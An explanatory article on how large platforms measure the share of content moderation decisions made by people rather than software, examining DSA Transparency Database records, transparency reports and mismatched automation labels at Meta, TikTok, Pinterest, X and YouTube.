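# The shrinking human share of content moderation decisions on online platforms

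## How does a platform decide about a post, and where do people come in?

Content moderation is deciding which posts, comments, adverts and accounts an online platform leaves alone and which it hides, demotes or removes. Software now makes most of the removal decisions on large platforms, many of which people once made. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automation handled 81% of Facebook's removals of user content in the European Union in the first half of 2025 (19.3 million of 23.8 million, excluding adverts and Marketplace listings).

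The human share is the fraction of moderation decisions in which a person judged the item before the decision took effect. People who quote it often leave out which decisions were counted. The same platform can truthfully report a human share of under 1% or of 80% for the same day, depending on which decisions it counts.

Much of the public evidence exists because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires platforms to explain and report their moderation decisions and to let users challenge them. Whenever a platform removes or restricts a user's content, it must give that user a statement of reasons, which includes the type of restriction, the grounds and the facts behind it. Online platforms also file each statement, without personal data, in the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission runs and anyone can search.

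A transparency report is a platform's periodic publication of aggregate figures on its moderation, such as the number of items it removed and the accuracy of its automated systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*, very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must publish one twice a year, and other services once a year.

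### The path of one post

Meta, which owns Facebook, has described step by step how its system handles a post such as a captioned photo. The system first applies rate limits, which stop crude bots by capping how fast an account can post. Next comes hash matching, in which software turns the image into a hash, a string of data that works as a fingerprint, and compares it with banks of hashes from material that reviewers have already found to break a rule. If the photo is identical or nearly identical to a banked one, Meta typically removes it, and can do so during upload, before anyone sees it.

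Matching detects only content that someone has already added to a database. Platforms rely on it for terrorist and copyrighted material, while a mix of software and people may handle toxic or hateful posts (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025, *Trading nuance for scale?*).

A photo without a match goes on to a classifier, a machine-learning model trained on past examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. A separate enforcement system uses that estimate to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Automatic removal begins at a score called the threshold. Meta reserved automatic removal for posts with an "extremely high likelihood of violation", according to its *How We Review Content* (2020). Posts that score lower but still look suspicious can join a queue for human review. Most of the rest stay up without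 anyone at the company looking at them.

Reviewers evaluate the posts in their queues one by one, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Meta says its software orders the queues by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break a rule. When reviewers find a violation, they also record which rule the post broke, and Meta uses that label to train the classifier. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* calls this feedback vital to keeping the system current. Automated decisions therefore reflect reviewers' earlier judgements, but they do not count towards the human share because no person judged the post in question.

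Users can also report posts, but a person won't necessarily review the report. According to Meta, software may decide the case alone if it can analyse the reported post. At busy times, sometimes no person reviewed the report. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) quoted the notice that users then received: "we weren't able to review your report this time".

The user whose photo was removed can then appeal, as can a user who reported a photo that stayed up. The DSA calls this an internal complaint. An appeal against a removal comes after the removal has taken effect, so an automated removal still counts as automated even if a person reviews the appeal.

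The last step is checking quality, which Meta begins before it fully launches a new classifier. The software logs the actions it would have taken, and reviewers grade the results. After launch, engineers track how often users appeal and win, and the company audits random samples of decisions by both the software and the reviewers. The audits let Meta estimate how often a system errs, but they don't correct wrongful removals outside the sample.

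### What moving the threshold does

The threshold is a number that somebody at the platform picks, and the human share depends heavily on it. Suppose an invented platform receives 100,000 posts in a day. Leave aside for the moment whatever hash matching and user reports catch. The classifier scores posts from 0 to 1, and 1,000 of them score 0.50 or more:

- 400 posts score 0.95 or more, and 392 of them break the rules.
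- 200 score from 0.90 up to 0.95, and 180 break the rules.
- 200 score from 0.80 up to 0.90, and 140 break the rules.
- 200 score from 0.50 up to 0.80, and 60 break the rules.

The platform removes everything above its threshold and sends the remainder of the 1,000 to reviewers. Assume, generously, that reviewers never make a mistake.

| Threshold | Automatic removals | Wrongful ones among them | Posts in the human queue | Reviewers' share of these removals |
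|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 600 | 49% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 28 | 400 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 88 | 200 | 7% |

Every row uses the same posts and the same classifier. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 means reviewers check 200 fewer posts, but it adds 20 wrongful removals. Lowering it again to 0.80 takes another 200 posts out of review and adds 60 wrongful removals. Each reduction in reviewers' work adds more wrongful removals than the one before because the classifier's confidence is lower for the remaining posts.

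Two standard measures of this tradeoff are precision, the share of items a system acted on that broke the rules, and recall, the share of all rule-breaking items that it acted on. If another 128 rule-breaking posts score below 0.50, there are 900 in all. Automatic removal at a threshold of 0.95 then has a precision of 98% (392 of 400) and a recall of 44% (392 of 900). Lowering the threshold to 0.80 reduces precision to 89% and raises recall to 79%.

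Lowering the threshold makes automatic removal less precise, and it doesn't catch more rule-breaking posts overall if reviewers get through the whole queue. Software and people together then remove the same 772 at every threshold, so the only benefits are less work for reviewers and faster removal. But if reviewers can judge only 300 posts a day and start with the highest scores, a threshold of 0.95 leaves 300 posts unread, about 130 of them rule-breaking. At 0.80, reviewers can finish the queue in a day, and the platform leaves up about 130 fewer harmful posts but takes down 80 more harmless ones. Growth in uploads without growth in staff therefore pushes a platform towards a lower threshold, even if its classifier never improves.

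Real classifiers are also much better at enforcing some rules than others. In Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025, automation handled 99% of spam removals, but only 15% of those for bullying and harassment and 11% of those for violence and incitement. People therefore still made most of the removal decisions under some of the rules where context matters most. Spam made up nearly half of all removals, and excluding it lowers the automated share from 81% to 66%, so the overall share depends a good deal on how much spam arrived that half-year.

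A platform can estimate precision by having people check a sample of its removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Those figures cover all of Meta's enforcement and do not separate out the decisions that software made alone. Recall is harder to estimate because the platform would have to know about the posts it missed.

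### A share of what?

The invented platform keeps its threshold at 0.90, and the example now includes the routes left out so far. Hash matching removes 150 uploads. User reports send 100 low-scoring posts to reviewers, who remove 50 of them. The day's restrictions now come to 1,000: 150 by matching, 600 by the classifier's score, 200 from the review queue and 50 after user reports. Users appeal 50 of these restrictions. People decide 40 of the appeals, and software decides the other 10.

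| Fraction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that a person judged, over all uploads | 500 of 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Restrictions that a person judged first, over all restrictions | 250 of 1,000 | 25% |
| Appeals that a person judged, over all appeals | 40 of 50 | 80% |

All three figures describe the same platform on the same day, and a spokesperson or a critic could cite any of them. The 0.5% is the share of material on the site that anyone at the company has examined, including the 250 posts that reviewers left up. The 25% is the likelihood that a person decided on a given removal. The 80% covers only the few people who complained, so a platform could have people hear every appeal and still make nearly all its removals without human judgement.

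Error rates also depend on the denominator. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta stated that its mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram, but about one in ten removals. In the same report, it announced a gradual shift towards large language models in content review.

### Finding a post and judging it

Platforms have long advertised their proactive rate, which is the number of items they found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by all the items they acted on. It can reach 99% in some categories, according to Meta's *Proactive rate*. On the invented platform it is 95%, because users' reports led to only 50 of the 1,000 restrictions. The rate does not measure automation, although it sounds as if it does. It would still be 95% if a reviewer had looked at each of the other 950 posts before the platform acted.

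The rate measures whether the platform or its users found a post first. Detection means that a person or software picks out a post as suspect, while the decision settles what happens to it. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, most removals following automated detection are automatic, but some posts go to review teams, who check them and then act.

TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 99.1% of them proactively, meaning before any user reported them, according to TikTok figures relayed in Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Automated systems both detected and removed 152.6 million of the videos, or 87%. If all of those count as proactive, about 21 million videos came down before any user reported them but without an automated removal. Reading the 99.1% as the automated share would wrongly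 include those videos.

Individual cases show the same distinction. On 18 May 2026 TikTok removed two videos under its misinformation rule. One had been uploaded ten days earlier, and its *Statement of reason details* (2026) lists "Yes" for automated detection and "Not Automated" for the decision. The other was uploaded the day it was removed, and its separate *Statement of reason details* (2026) lists "Yes" for detection but "Fully automated" for the decision. Both videos would raise a proactive rate equally, but only the older one adds to the human share of restrictions. A user's report also led TikTok to remove a text that day for breaking its harassment rule, and the *Statement of reason details* (2026) for that removal lists "No" for automated detection and "Not Automated" for the decision.

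### One judgement, a thousand removals

With hash matching, a reviewer who finds that an image breaks a rule adds its hash to a database, and software might then remove a thousand identical uploads over the following months. It is unclear whether to count these removals as a thousand automated decisions, since a person judged the original image.

The reviewer judged only the original post. Each later upload is a new post by somebody else, perhaps with a caption that condemns what the image shows, and each removal restricts a different user, who is owed a separate statement of reasons. Nobody looked at any of the thousand later uploads before they were removed, so under the definition of the human share, only the original removal is a human decision and the rest are fully automated.

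The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions at users' request, dealt with such a case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. A reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank of material connected with criminal organisations, although Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank. In January 2022 the software matched the user's post to the banked image and removed the post. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule.

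Meta also removed identical posts by other people. Of those users, 215 appealed and 210 won. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later. Meta restored the remaining posts only after the Board took up the case, and it did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* later described early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find material banked by mistake.

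The cartoon shows the risk of automatically copying a reviewer's decision, but copying is also the most defensible kind of automation. When the reviewer is right and the context hardly matters, software can repeat the decision a thousand times more consistently than a thousand tired people would. When a classifier judges a post unlike any that a reviewer has seen, it has no such decision to repeat. The label "fully automated" covers both cases, so a falling human share could mean more of either.

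Platforms do not always count decisions about copies as automated, either. Meta states in its August 2025 report for Facebook that people review all the notices of illegal content that users file under the DSA, and that for duplicate notices it applies "the original manual decision". It does not specify whether duplicates are several notices about one post or notices about separate uploads of the same image. In the first case, calling the decision manual is fair because a person did judge the post. In the second, Meta is counting as manual what its matching system does automatically everywhere else.

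## What does the EU's database of moderation decisions show?

On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's DSA Transparency Database listed 3,804,771,378 statements of reasons from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days and gave the share of fully automated decisions as 43%.

That is about half the automated share that Facebook and TikTok report for their own removals. Much of the gap exists because most of the statements come from platforms that aren't social media.

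### Who has to file

Cloud storage and web hosting companies must also give their users statements of reasons, but only online platforms must file copies in the database. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines online platforms as services that store users' material and spread it to the public, such as social networks, app stores and marketplaces.

The largest platforms began submitting their moderation decisions in September 2023. The requirement has covered most other platforms since February 2024, except micro and small enterprises, according to the European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026). Smaller companies were slow to appear in the data. They first have to register through their national regulator and test their submissions, and Nordot's *Companies see backlog in DSA transparency database* described a queue in mid-2024.

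The number of filers has grown since then, but the newcomers barely affect the totals. Kieran Maynard's public query tool for the data covers only the 60 biggest filers, which account for about 99.97% of all statements, according to Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*. If that proportion held in September 2026, the other 300 or so platforms together filed about 1.1 million of the 3.8 billion statements.

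Platforms file statements continuously, and the big ones use software to send them in batches of up to 100. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from this arrangement. Each record gives the dates when the user posted the content, when the restriction took effect, and when the statement reached the database (FOSDEM, *Unlocking Transparency in Platforms’ Content Moderation Activities*, 2025).

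### The two fields on automation

The DSA itself is brief on this point. *Article 17* requires, where applicable, "information on the use of automated means in taking the decision", including whether automated means found the content. The database turns that sentence into two compulsory fields, which the European Commission's *API and Schema* lists:

- Automated detection, which takes "Yes" or "No".
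- Automated decision, which takes "Fully automated", "Partially automated" or "Not Automated".

The fields are independent, so besides the combinations in the TikTok removals described earlier, a platform can enter "No" for detection and "Fully automated" for the decision, as when a user reports a comment and software removes it without a reviewer. A separate compulsory field records whether the case began with some kind of outside notice or on the platform's own initiative.

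The label "partially automated" is hard to interpret because it could plausibly cover two kinds of decision. A reviewer might confirm a removal that software proposed, or software might apply a reviewer's earlier ruling to a new copy. A person judges the specific item before the decision takes effect only in the first case. The European Commission's *Research API* documentation gives the example of a listing that Amazon disabled in Germany in July 2024 under the country's electronic equipment law. Amazon labelled the decision partially automated and cited the law in the free-text field, but did not explain which part a person did.

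The remaining 57% includes both decisions that people made and decisions that were only partially automated, and the front page does not separate them. The human share of these restrictions is therefore at most 57%, if every platform labels its decisions correctly.

### How the headline has moved

The Commission's figure covers a rolling window of 180 days, so it changes daily, and copies from different dates form a short series. On 23 August 2026, the European Commission put the automated share at 42%. The database's search page, the European Commission's *Search “Statements of reasons”*, covers the same rolling window but gives only a total, which rose from 2.42 billion on 24 June to 3.07 billion by 21 July. The earliest figure for 2026 is second-hand and comes from February, when heise online's *50 million times right* cited the Commission as saying that automated systems make half of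 all moderation decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Statements | Active platforms | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| February (heise online) | over 3.6 billion | 266 | "half" |
| 24 June | 2.42 billion | not given | not given |
| 21 July | 3.07 billion | not given | not given |
| 23 August | 3.71 billion | 365 | 42% |
| 2 September | 3.80 billion | 367 | 43% |

These figures are weak evidence for any trend in automation. The 42% and 43% are both rounded, so the real increase could be anything from almost nothing to almost two points. The February "half" may also be rounded, and the Commission may have calculated it over a different period.

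The totals, which are more informative, grew by 57% in the ten weeks to 2 September. It is much more likely that one or two very large filers changed how much they filed than that hundreds of companies all found so much more to restrict in one summer.

An older copy of the search page probably isn't evidence of an even bigger jump. It showed only 287 million statements on 17 July 2025, but the European Commission had changed the database's format on 1 July, and the search probably counted only statements in the new format. If so, the 287 million cover 16 days, which is equivalent to about 3.2 billion over 180 days and in line with the 2026 totals.

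The format change removed or renamed several categories of violation, including the one for pornography, so a series by category breaks in July 2025. The change matters less for data on automation, because the Commission's list of changes doesn't include either of the automation fields.

### One shopping service files most of the statements

According to EPIC's *European Commission Publishes Interactive Summary of Platform Content Moderation Data* (2024), the Commission's dashboard covered nearly 3.5 billion statements at the start of February 2024, and over 2.8 billion of them (about 80%) came from Google Shopping, a price-comparison service.

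Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* reports that Google Shopping still files the large majority of statements, hundreds of millions a month. Nearly all of them concern product listings that Google took down as out of scope for the service. TikTok, Facebook, Pinterest, Amazon and AliExpress file most of the rest. Maynard's estimate for all platforms, a couple of billion statements a month, is about three times what the Commission's total for September 2026 implies, so his proportions are safer to use than his volumes.

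The front page of 2 September fits this description. Two of the three most common violations it lists are "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products" and "Consumer information infringements". The search page of 24 June lists fifty consecutive statements, all from Google Shopping or AliExpress. Fifty consecutive entries are not a random sample, however, and the equivalent page from July has many from TikTok and Pinterest.

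If Google Shopping still files 80% of the statements, a total of 43% is compatible with any automated share on social media, from 0% to 100%. The total would be 43% if Google Shopping automated 54% of its decisions and every other platform automated none, or if Google Shopping automated 29% and every other platform automated everything.

The overall share of decisions made by software alone can also change when no platform changes how it moderates. In an invented database with two filers, a shopping service always decides 30% of its cases by software alone, and a video app 90%. In the second half of the year, the shopping service signs up many new merchants, whose listings break its rules as often as everyone else's, and its statements rise from 600 million to 1,080 million. The video app files 300 million in each half.

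| | Shopping service: fully automated | Video app: fully automated | Both together | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 180m of 600m (30%) | 270m of 300m (90%) | 450m of 900m | 50% |
| Second half | 324m of 1,080m (30%) | 270m of 300m (90%) | 594m of 1,380m | 43% |

The total automated share falls by seven percentage points only because the less automated company now makes a larger proportion of all decisions. Both companies work exactly as before, and software makes 144 million more decisions than in the first half.

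A real change can be hidden in the same way. If the video app had dismissed all its reviewers in July and automated every decision, the total would have been 624 million automated decisions out of 1,380 million, or 45%. A newspaper could then have reported that automation had declined that half-year, even though the app had stopped using human reviewers.

The invented totals fall from "half" to 43%, as the Commission's figures did between February and September 2026. So nobody can infer from the real drop that people took back any decisions, though the example doesn't prove that a change in the mix caused that drop.

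We can avoid this problem by following a single platform, such as TikTok, over time, or by keeping each platform's weight fixed at its level in a base period. In the table, using the first half's weights gives 50% in both halves, which correctly shows no change. Both methods require a breakdown by platform. The Commission's research interface provides this and can group statements by platform and by type of automated decision for any day in the past six months.

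### What the early studies found

Researchers began to analyse the database within months of its opening. Most left out Google Shopping because it made up so much of the data, and selected social media platforms instead.

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) examined 156 million statements from eight platforms over two months. Most decisions were automated, both in finding content and in choosing what to do with it. X was the exception and reported using no automation. The pooled result therefore has the same weakness as the Commission's headline figure, on a smaller scale, because it averages a platform that claimed 0% with others far above 50%.

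In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analyzed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They found large differences in how each platform moderated and how much it automated. They also found many inconsistent records, especially from X. X's claim that it automated nothing is therefore a poor basis for estimating human work.

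Kaushal and colleagues analyzed a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023 and assessed whether the platforms' filings met the DSA's legal requirements.

Papaevangelou and Votta used the largest of the four datasets, with 439 million statements that eight very large platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. That is about an eighth of the nearly 3.5 billion statements on the dashboard at the end of the period, which suggests that platforms of this kind account for little of the headline total.

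They also linked automation to speed. Each record has a date for the content and a date for the restriction, so researchers can calculate how many days the item was up. Software is surely faster than people on any given post, but software and reviewers handle different posts. Software that matches a known image can block it during upload, with a delay of zero days. A reviewer often sees a post only because a user reported it, perhaps weeks after it appeared. Those weeks count towards the delay, so part of the link would exist even if reviewers decided instantly. The dates also have no hours or minutes, so researchers can't distinguish a removal within seconds from one the same evening.

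The four studies all draw on the same few months, from September 2023 to January 2024, and on much the same platforms, so agreement between them mostly confirms that the researchers read the records correctly. They also predate the duty on smaller platforms and the new format. They are good evidence of what the big social networks claimed in late 2023, but they can't replace figures from 2026.

Checking them from scratch has become difficult too. The Commission removes statements from the search after 180 days and moves the daily files from its download page to an internal archive after 540 days. Under that policy, by September 2026 the public files went back only to about March 2025. The dashboard keeps aggregate statistics for five years, so researchers can still recalculate a platform's automated share for earlier periods, but they can't reread the older statements behind it.

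Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 1.58 billion moderation actions by eight social media platforms over eight months around the European Parliament election of June 2024. They found no substantial change in moderation around the vote, but could not tell whether the platforms had kept their practices the same or had made changes that the database's structure hid.

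### What the records leave out

A platform files a statement only when it restricts something, so the database has no record of posts that reviewers read and leave up. On the previous section's invented platform, people judged 500 posts in a day and restricted 250, so the database would contain half of their work. It would hardly change if the platform stopped reviewing a kind of post that its reviewers nearly always cleared. It also omits harmful posts that software scored too low for anyone to look at. The database can be used to calculate only the human share of restrictions, which can't be converted into a share of everything people checked.

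The database also has little information on the language of the content. Platforms may leave the language field empty, and the Commission's dashboard offers no breakdown by language or by member state. The compulsory territory field is a poor substitute, because a platform that removes an Estonian post throughout the EU enters all 27 countries. This is a serious gap for studying human review, because a company could employ many people who read German and none who read Estonian, and its overall human share would look the same as if it had spread its reviewers evenly across languages.

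The database also can't be used to determine whether a decision was right. It doesn't contain the post, so outsiders can't compare the content with the rule. The platform writes the explanation itself, and no one audits the entries. The database has no field for whether the user appealed or won. If software wrongly removes a photo and a person restores it a week later, the statement has no field for the correction.

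The explanations can be sparse even on points the format does cover. A platform that removes something under its own rules can also state whether it considered the content illegal. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms, which a language model coded and the author checked. Only five had "No" as the answer. One statement per platform is far too few to compare companies, and the paper doesn't treat the gaps as a defect, since the database exists for transparency at scale and must exclude personal data. The fuller notices that users received might also have contained more.

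Researchers can apply to regulators for access to platforms' data under Article 40 of the DSA, and the Commission suggests in its FAQ that they might use it to obtain the posts behind particular statements. They could then have people judge a sample of fully automated removals and count the mistakes.

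## Do the database and the platforms' own reports agree?

For the second half of 2025, three of the EU's eight largest social media platforms (Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest) reported roughly as many restrictions in the DSA Transparency Database as in their own transparency reports. But for all three, the two sources conflict on how many of those restrictions software decided alone. For the other five platforms, the total number of restrictions also differs between the two sources.

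Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) made this comparison in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, using all 630 million statements that the eight platforms filed in those six months and the platforms' reports for the same period. Trujillo and Cresci had also worked on *The DSA Transparency Database*, the audit of the database's first 100 days, and they found many of the same faults two years later.

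### The common template

Researchers used to make such comparisons by hand, because each platform laid out its report differently. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires all of them to use the same machine-readable tables. Very large platforms must publish reports for January to June and July to December within two months of the end of each period. The first reports in this format covered July to December 2025.

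The European Commission says people can now check the database against the platforms' own reports, because the database's July 2025 format uses the template's categories of violation.

The template has a table for own-initiative actions, which are restrictions that a platform imposes without an official order or a legal notice. The name is a little misleading. Maynard points out in *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6* that when a user reports a post for breaking the platform's rules, that report is not a legal notice, so most platforms count the resulting removal as their own initiative.

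### Two measures of disagreement

To compare counts, Trujillo and colleagues divide the number of actions in the report by the number in the database and take the natural logarithm, which they call log-odds. Zero means the counts are equal. A value of +0.69 means the report has twice as many actions, and −0.69 means the database has twice as many.

They compare shares using Cohen's h, which for two proportions p and q is the absolute difference between 2·arcsin(√p) and 2·arcsin(√q). It is 0 when the shares are identical and π, about 3.14, when one is 0% and the other 100%. The same gap in percentage points gives a larger h near either end of the scale. For example, h is 0.20 for 50% and 60%, but 0.48 for 89% and 99%. This suits the human share, because moving from 89% to 99% automation leaves people judging one item in a hundred instead of eleven. A significance test would be useless here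 because, with samples this large, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

### How many actions?

The table gives own-initiative actions under each platform's own terms for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | In the database | In the report | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87m | 171.81m | −0.07 |
| Instagram | 53.09m | 55.92m | +0.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57m | 184.34m | +0.09 |
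| TikTok | 169.18m | 258.69m | +0.42 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15m | 4.01m | +3.30 |
| Snapchat | 0.69m | 19.79m | +3.36 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17m | 29.95m | +5.19 |
| YouTube, adverts | 48.98m | 48.25m | −0.02 |
| X | none | 20.87m | no value |

In its own reporting, YouTube counted nearly 180 times as many actions on user content as it filed in the database, but its two counts for adverts are almost equal. Adverts make up 94% of YouTube's statements in the database, so anyone who downloads them to study how it treats videos and comments is mostly looking at adverts.

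X has no own-initiative statements in the database. It files statements only for content it considers illegal, and attributes every case to an unspecified notice. It filed about 220,000 statements in six months, while its own report lists 20.87 million own-initiative actions.

Classification partly explains Snapchat's gap, since it marked only 28% of its statements as own-initiative and most of the rest as responses to legal notices. But all its statements total 2.45 million, far below the figure in its report. That figure is uncertain because Maynard gives a different total, 11.28 million, for the same half-year. The regulation lets platforms publish corrected versions of a report, which might explain why the two report totals differ.

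TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and its median delay between decision and filing was 17.6 days. Late filing can't explain why a third of its actions are missing. A delay of that length would push only about a tenth of a half-year's decisions past the end of December, and late statements about June decisions would have partly replaced them.

Some mismatch is legitimate, because one statement can cover several restrictions and the DSA does not require a statement for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers a lot of spam. A platform could properly count spam removals in its report without filing statements for them. That might explain part of the shortfall at YouTube or Snapchat.

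### How many of them did software decide?

Meta reported that automation alone handled 86.7% of Facebook's own-initiative actions and 80.5% of Instagram's, according to Maynard's compilation of the reports. In the database, however, Meta labelled none of its statements for either platform "Fully automated". The mismatch is older than the template. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) mentions it among the problems earlier researchers had found.

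When Trujillo and colleagues counted partially automated decisions as automated, most of Facebook's discrepancy disappeared. Meta must therefore be labelling most of the decisions behind the discrepancy "Partially automated".

Pinterest reported that software alone handled 99.4% of the actions it took on its own initiative, but in the database it marked 99% of its statements as found without automation and decided with partial automation. Taken literally, those labels mean that people found more than 900,000 offending Pins every day for six months. Trujillo and colleagues measured their largest gap in automation at Pinterest, even after merging the partial and full labels, presumably because they counted an action as automated only if its detection was automated too.

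Pinterest's figures may be reconcilable if a reviewer judges one image and software then removes every saved copy, with Pinterest crediting the person with finding the image and calling the removals partially automated. The age of the content is consistent with this, since the median Pin had been up for 372 days before Pinterest acted on it. If so, the removal of the copies was fully automated, as with any hash match.

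In the database, X marked practically all its statements "Not Automated" and dated nearly every decision to the day of the post. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. Someone would have had to see the post and send a notice, and a reviewer would have had to act on it, all on the same day. X might instead be entering the decision date in both fields, in which case the post dates are wrong and the label could be right. X also described almost all the items as synthetic media and only a few dozen as text, although the service is full of text posts. In its transparency report, X attributed 93.4% of its own-initiative actions to automation alone.

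TikTok's figures on automation are the most consistent of these platforms'. It labelled 91% of its statements in the database fully automated and reported that 85.1% of its actions were solely automated. But it reported about 39 million actions that were not solely automated and filed only about 15 million statements without the "Fully automated" label. If both labels mean the same thing, people were involved in about a quarter of the actions missing from the database, compared with 9% of those TikTok filed.

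The disagreement extends beyond social media. Maynard's figures for 24 very large services add up to 3.69 billion solely automated actions out of 4.29 billion, or 86%, twice the 43% shown on the database's front page in September 2026. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the periods differ and the 86% covers only own-initiative actions under the services' own terms. But the large number of statements from shopping services no longer seems enough to explain the database's low figure. Google Shopping filed 59% of all statements in the second half of 2025, and it reported that 88% of its own-initiative actions were solely automated.

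### Why the labels differ

Much of the discrepancy arises because the European Commission does not define any of the three labels for how automated a decision was. People write the rules, label the training examples and choose the threshold for every classifier, so a company can call almost any automated removal "partially automated" without lying. Meta's and Pinterest's labels make sense if the companies read the term that broadly.

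The template is also ambiguous about what its automation column should count. The heading is "Number of measures taken after detection with solely automated means", but the instruction is to report measures taken "solely using automated means". If software finds a listing and a person removes it, the removal counts under the heading but not under the instruction. Maynard treats the column as a count of automated detection, whereas Trujillo and colleagues compare it with automated decisions.

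Platforms seem to have interpreted the column differently too. Google Shopping entered 1.915 billion, within half a percent of the 1.923 billion statements for which it reported automated detection in the database. Amazon reported automated detection in 130 million statements but entered 24 million in the column. This suggests that Google counted the cases its software detected and Amazon counted those its software decided, though Google's software may also have decided every case it detected.

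Vague definitions can't explain X's labels or the millions missing from YouTube's figures. Trujillo and colleagues suggest these problems arise because separate teams prepare the database entries and the transparency reports. They scored each platform's reporting from 1 to 5. X got 1.00 for its database entries and 4.67 for its transparency report, which tied with Meta's as the best of the eight. The scores involve expert judgement, but a gap that wide within one company is hard to attribute to a general reluctance to disclose. YouTube's figures match almost perfectly for adverts but not for user content, so it also looks as if YouTube has two internal systems and only one is properly connected to the database. This is an inference from outside the companies, and nobody at them has confirmed it in the study.

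Legal caution is a third possible explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect a person. Regulators may interpret "decision" broadly. The European Data Protection Board (2025) did not rule out that a recommender system's choice of what to show someone could qualify. A lawyer might therefore object to writing "Fully automated" on a record about one identifiable user's post but accept the same admission in an aggregate report.

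Legal caution is the weakest of the three explanations. It would fit Meta and Pinterest, but so would the ambiguity of the terms, and there is no direct evidence that caution is the motive. TikTok operates under the same law and applies the label to nine statements in ten.

If Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest had labelled their statements in line with their own reports, about 370 million more statements would have been marked "Fully automated" in the second half of 2025. These make up around 10% of all statements in the database for that period.

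### What the reform left alone

Critics had complained about the database's quality well before the template arrived. Kaushal and colleagues warned that it relies on what platforms choose to declare about themselves. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites an earlier finding that platforms formally comply but leave out many optional details.

*EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*, by ITIF, an American think tank that is generally critical of EU technology rules, examined all the filings from 31 July 2024. It objected that many platforms used the vague category "scope of platform service", and that another category combined illegal speech with speech that is harmful but legal. Both complaints apply despite the small sample of one day, because they concern the form itself.

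The 2025 reform replaced "scope of platform service" with "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which is no more informative. In September 2026, the European Commission's front page showed this new category as the most reported violation. The combined category for illegal or harmful speech remains.

Platforms may choose vague categories partly because the database has none that fit their rules. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' published rules and found that they partly cover different subjects. The evidence is tentative because it relies on an automated classifier that agreed only modestly with a single human annotator.

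Platforms also didn't follow parts of the template that were clear. YouTube supplied a link to a PDF where the form required its user numbers, and several platforms gave the accuracy of their automated systems by country although the template asks for it by language. Trujillo and colleagues recommend explicit definitions for the automation labels and an automatic check of every report before publication. The European Commission already runs consistency checks on the database, but all of X's statements would pass a check for blank or malformed fields. To catch the discrepancy, someone has to compare the labels with X's report.

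### Rules for reading a human-share figure

Anyone who quotes a human share from either source can avoid the worst mistakes with a few habits:

- Use the transparency report for a platform's overall share, and the database for dates and individual decisions. At X, LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube, the database has too few of the platform's actions to support an overall figure. Where the two sources disagree, quote both.
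- Find out which actions the figure covers. Facebook's automated share was 81% in the first half of 2025 and 87% in the second, but the first figure covers only removals of user content and the second covers actions of all kinds. More than three quarters of Meta's statements for the second period concern accounts. The six points are no evidence of a trend.
- Treat a figure from the template's automation column with care, since the platform may have counted what software found or what it decided.
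- Treat "Partially automated" as unknown and calculate the human share twice, once with those decisions counted as human and once without. For TikTok this gives at most 9%. For Pinterest it gives anything from about 1% to about 99%, so its database labels can't settle the question.
- Select database records by the date of the restriction, since Pinterest filed nothing for 16 days in October 2025 and then caught up within a week.
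- Before reading a sudden change as a change in moderation, check whether the platform has started using a different label. If Meta began to mark its automated removals "Fully automated" tomorrow, its human share in the database would collapse overnight without a single reviewer losing any work.

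## How did the human share change at TikTok as volume grew?

Between April and June 2026, TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide and credited 97.4% of the removals to automation. In the same months of 2022, it removed 113.8 million and credited about 42% to automation. Total removals grew by 65% between the two quarters, while removals not credited to automation fell from about 66 million to 5 million.

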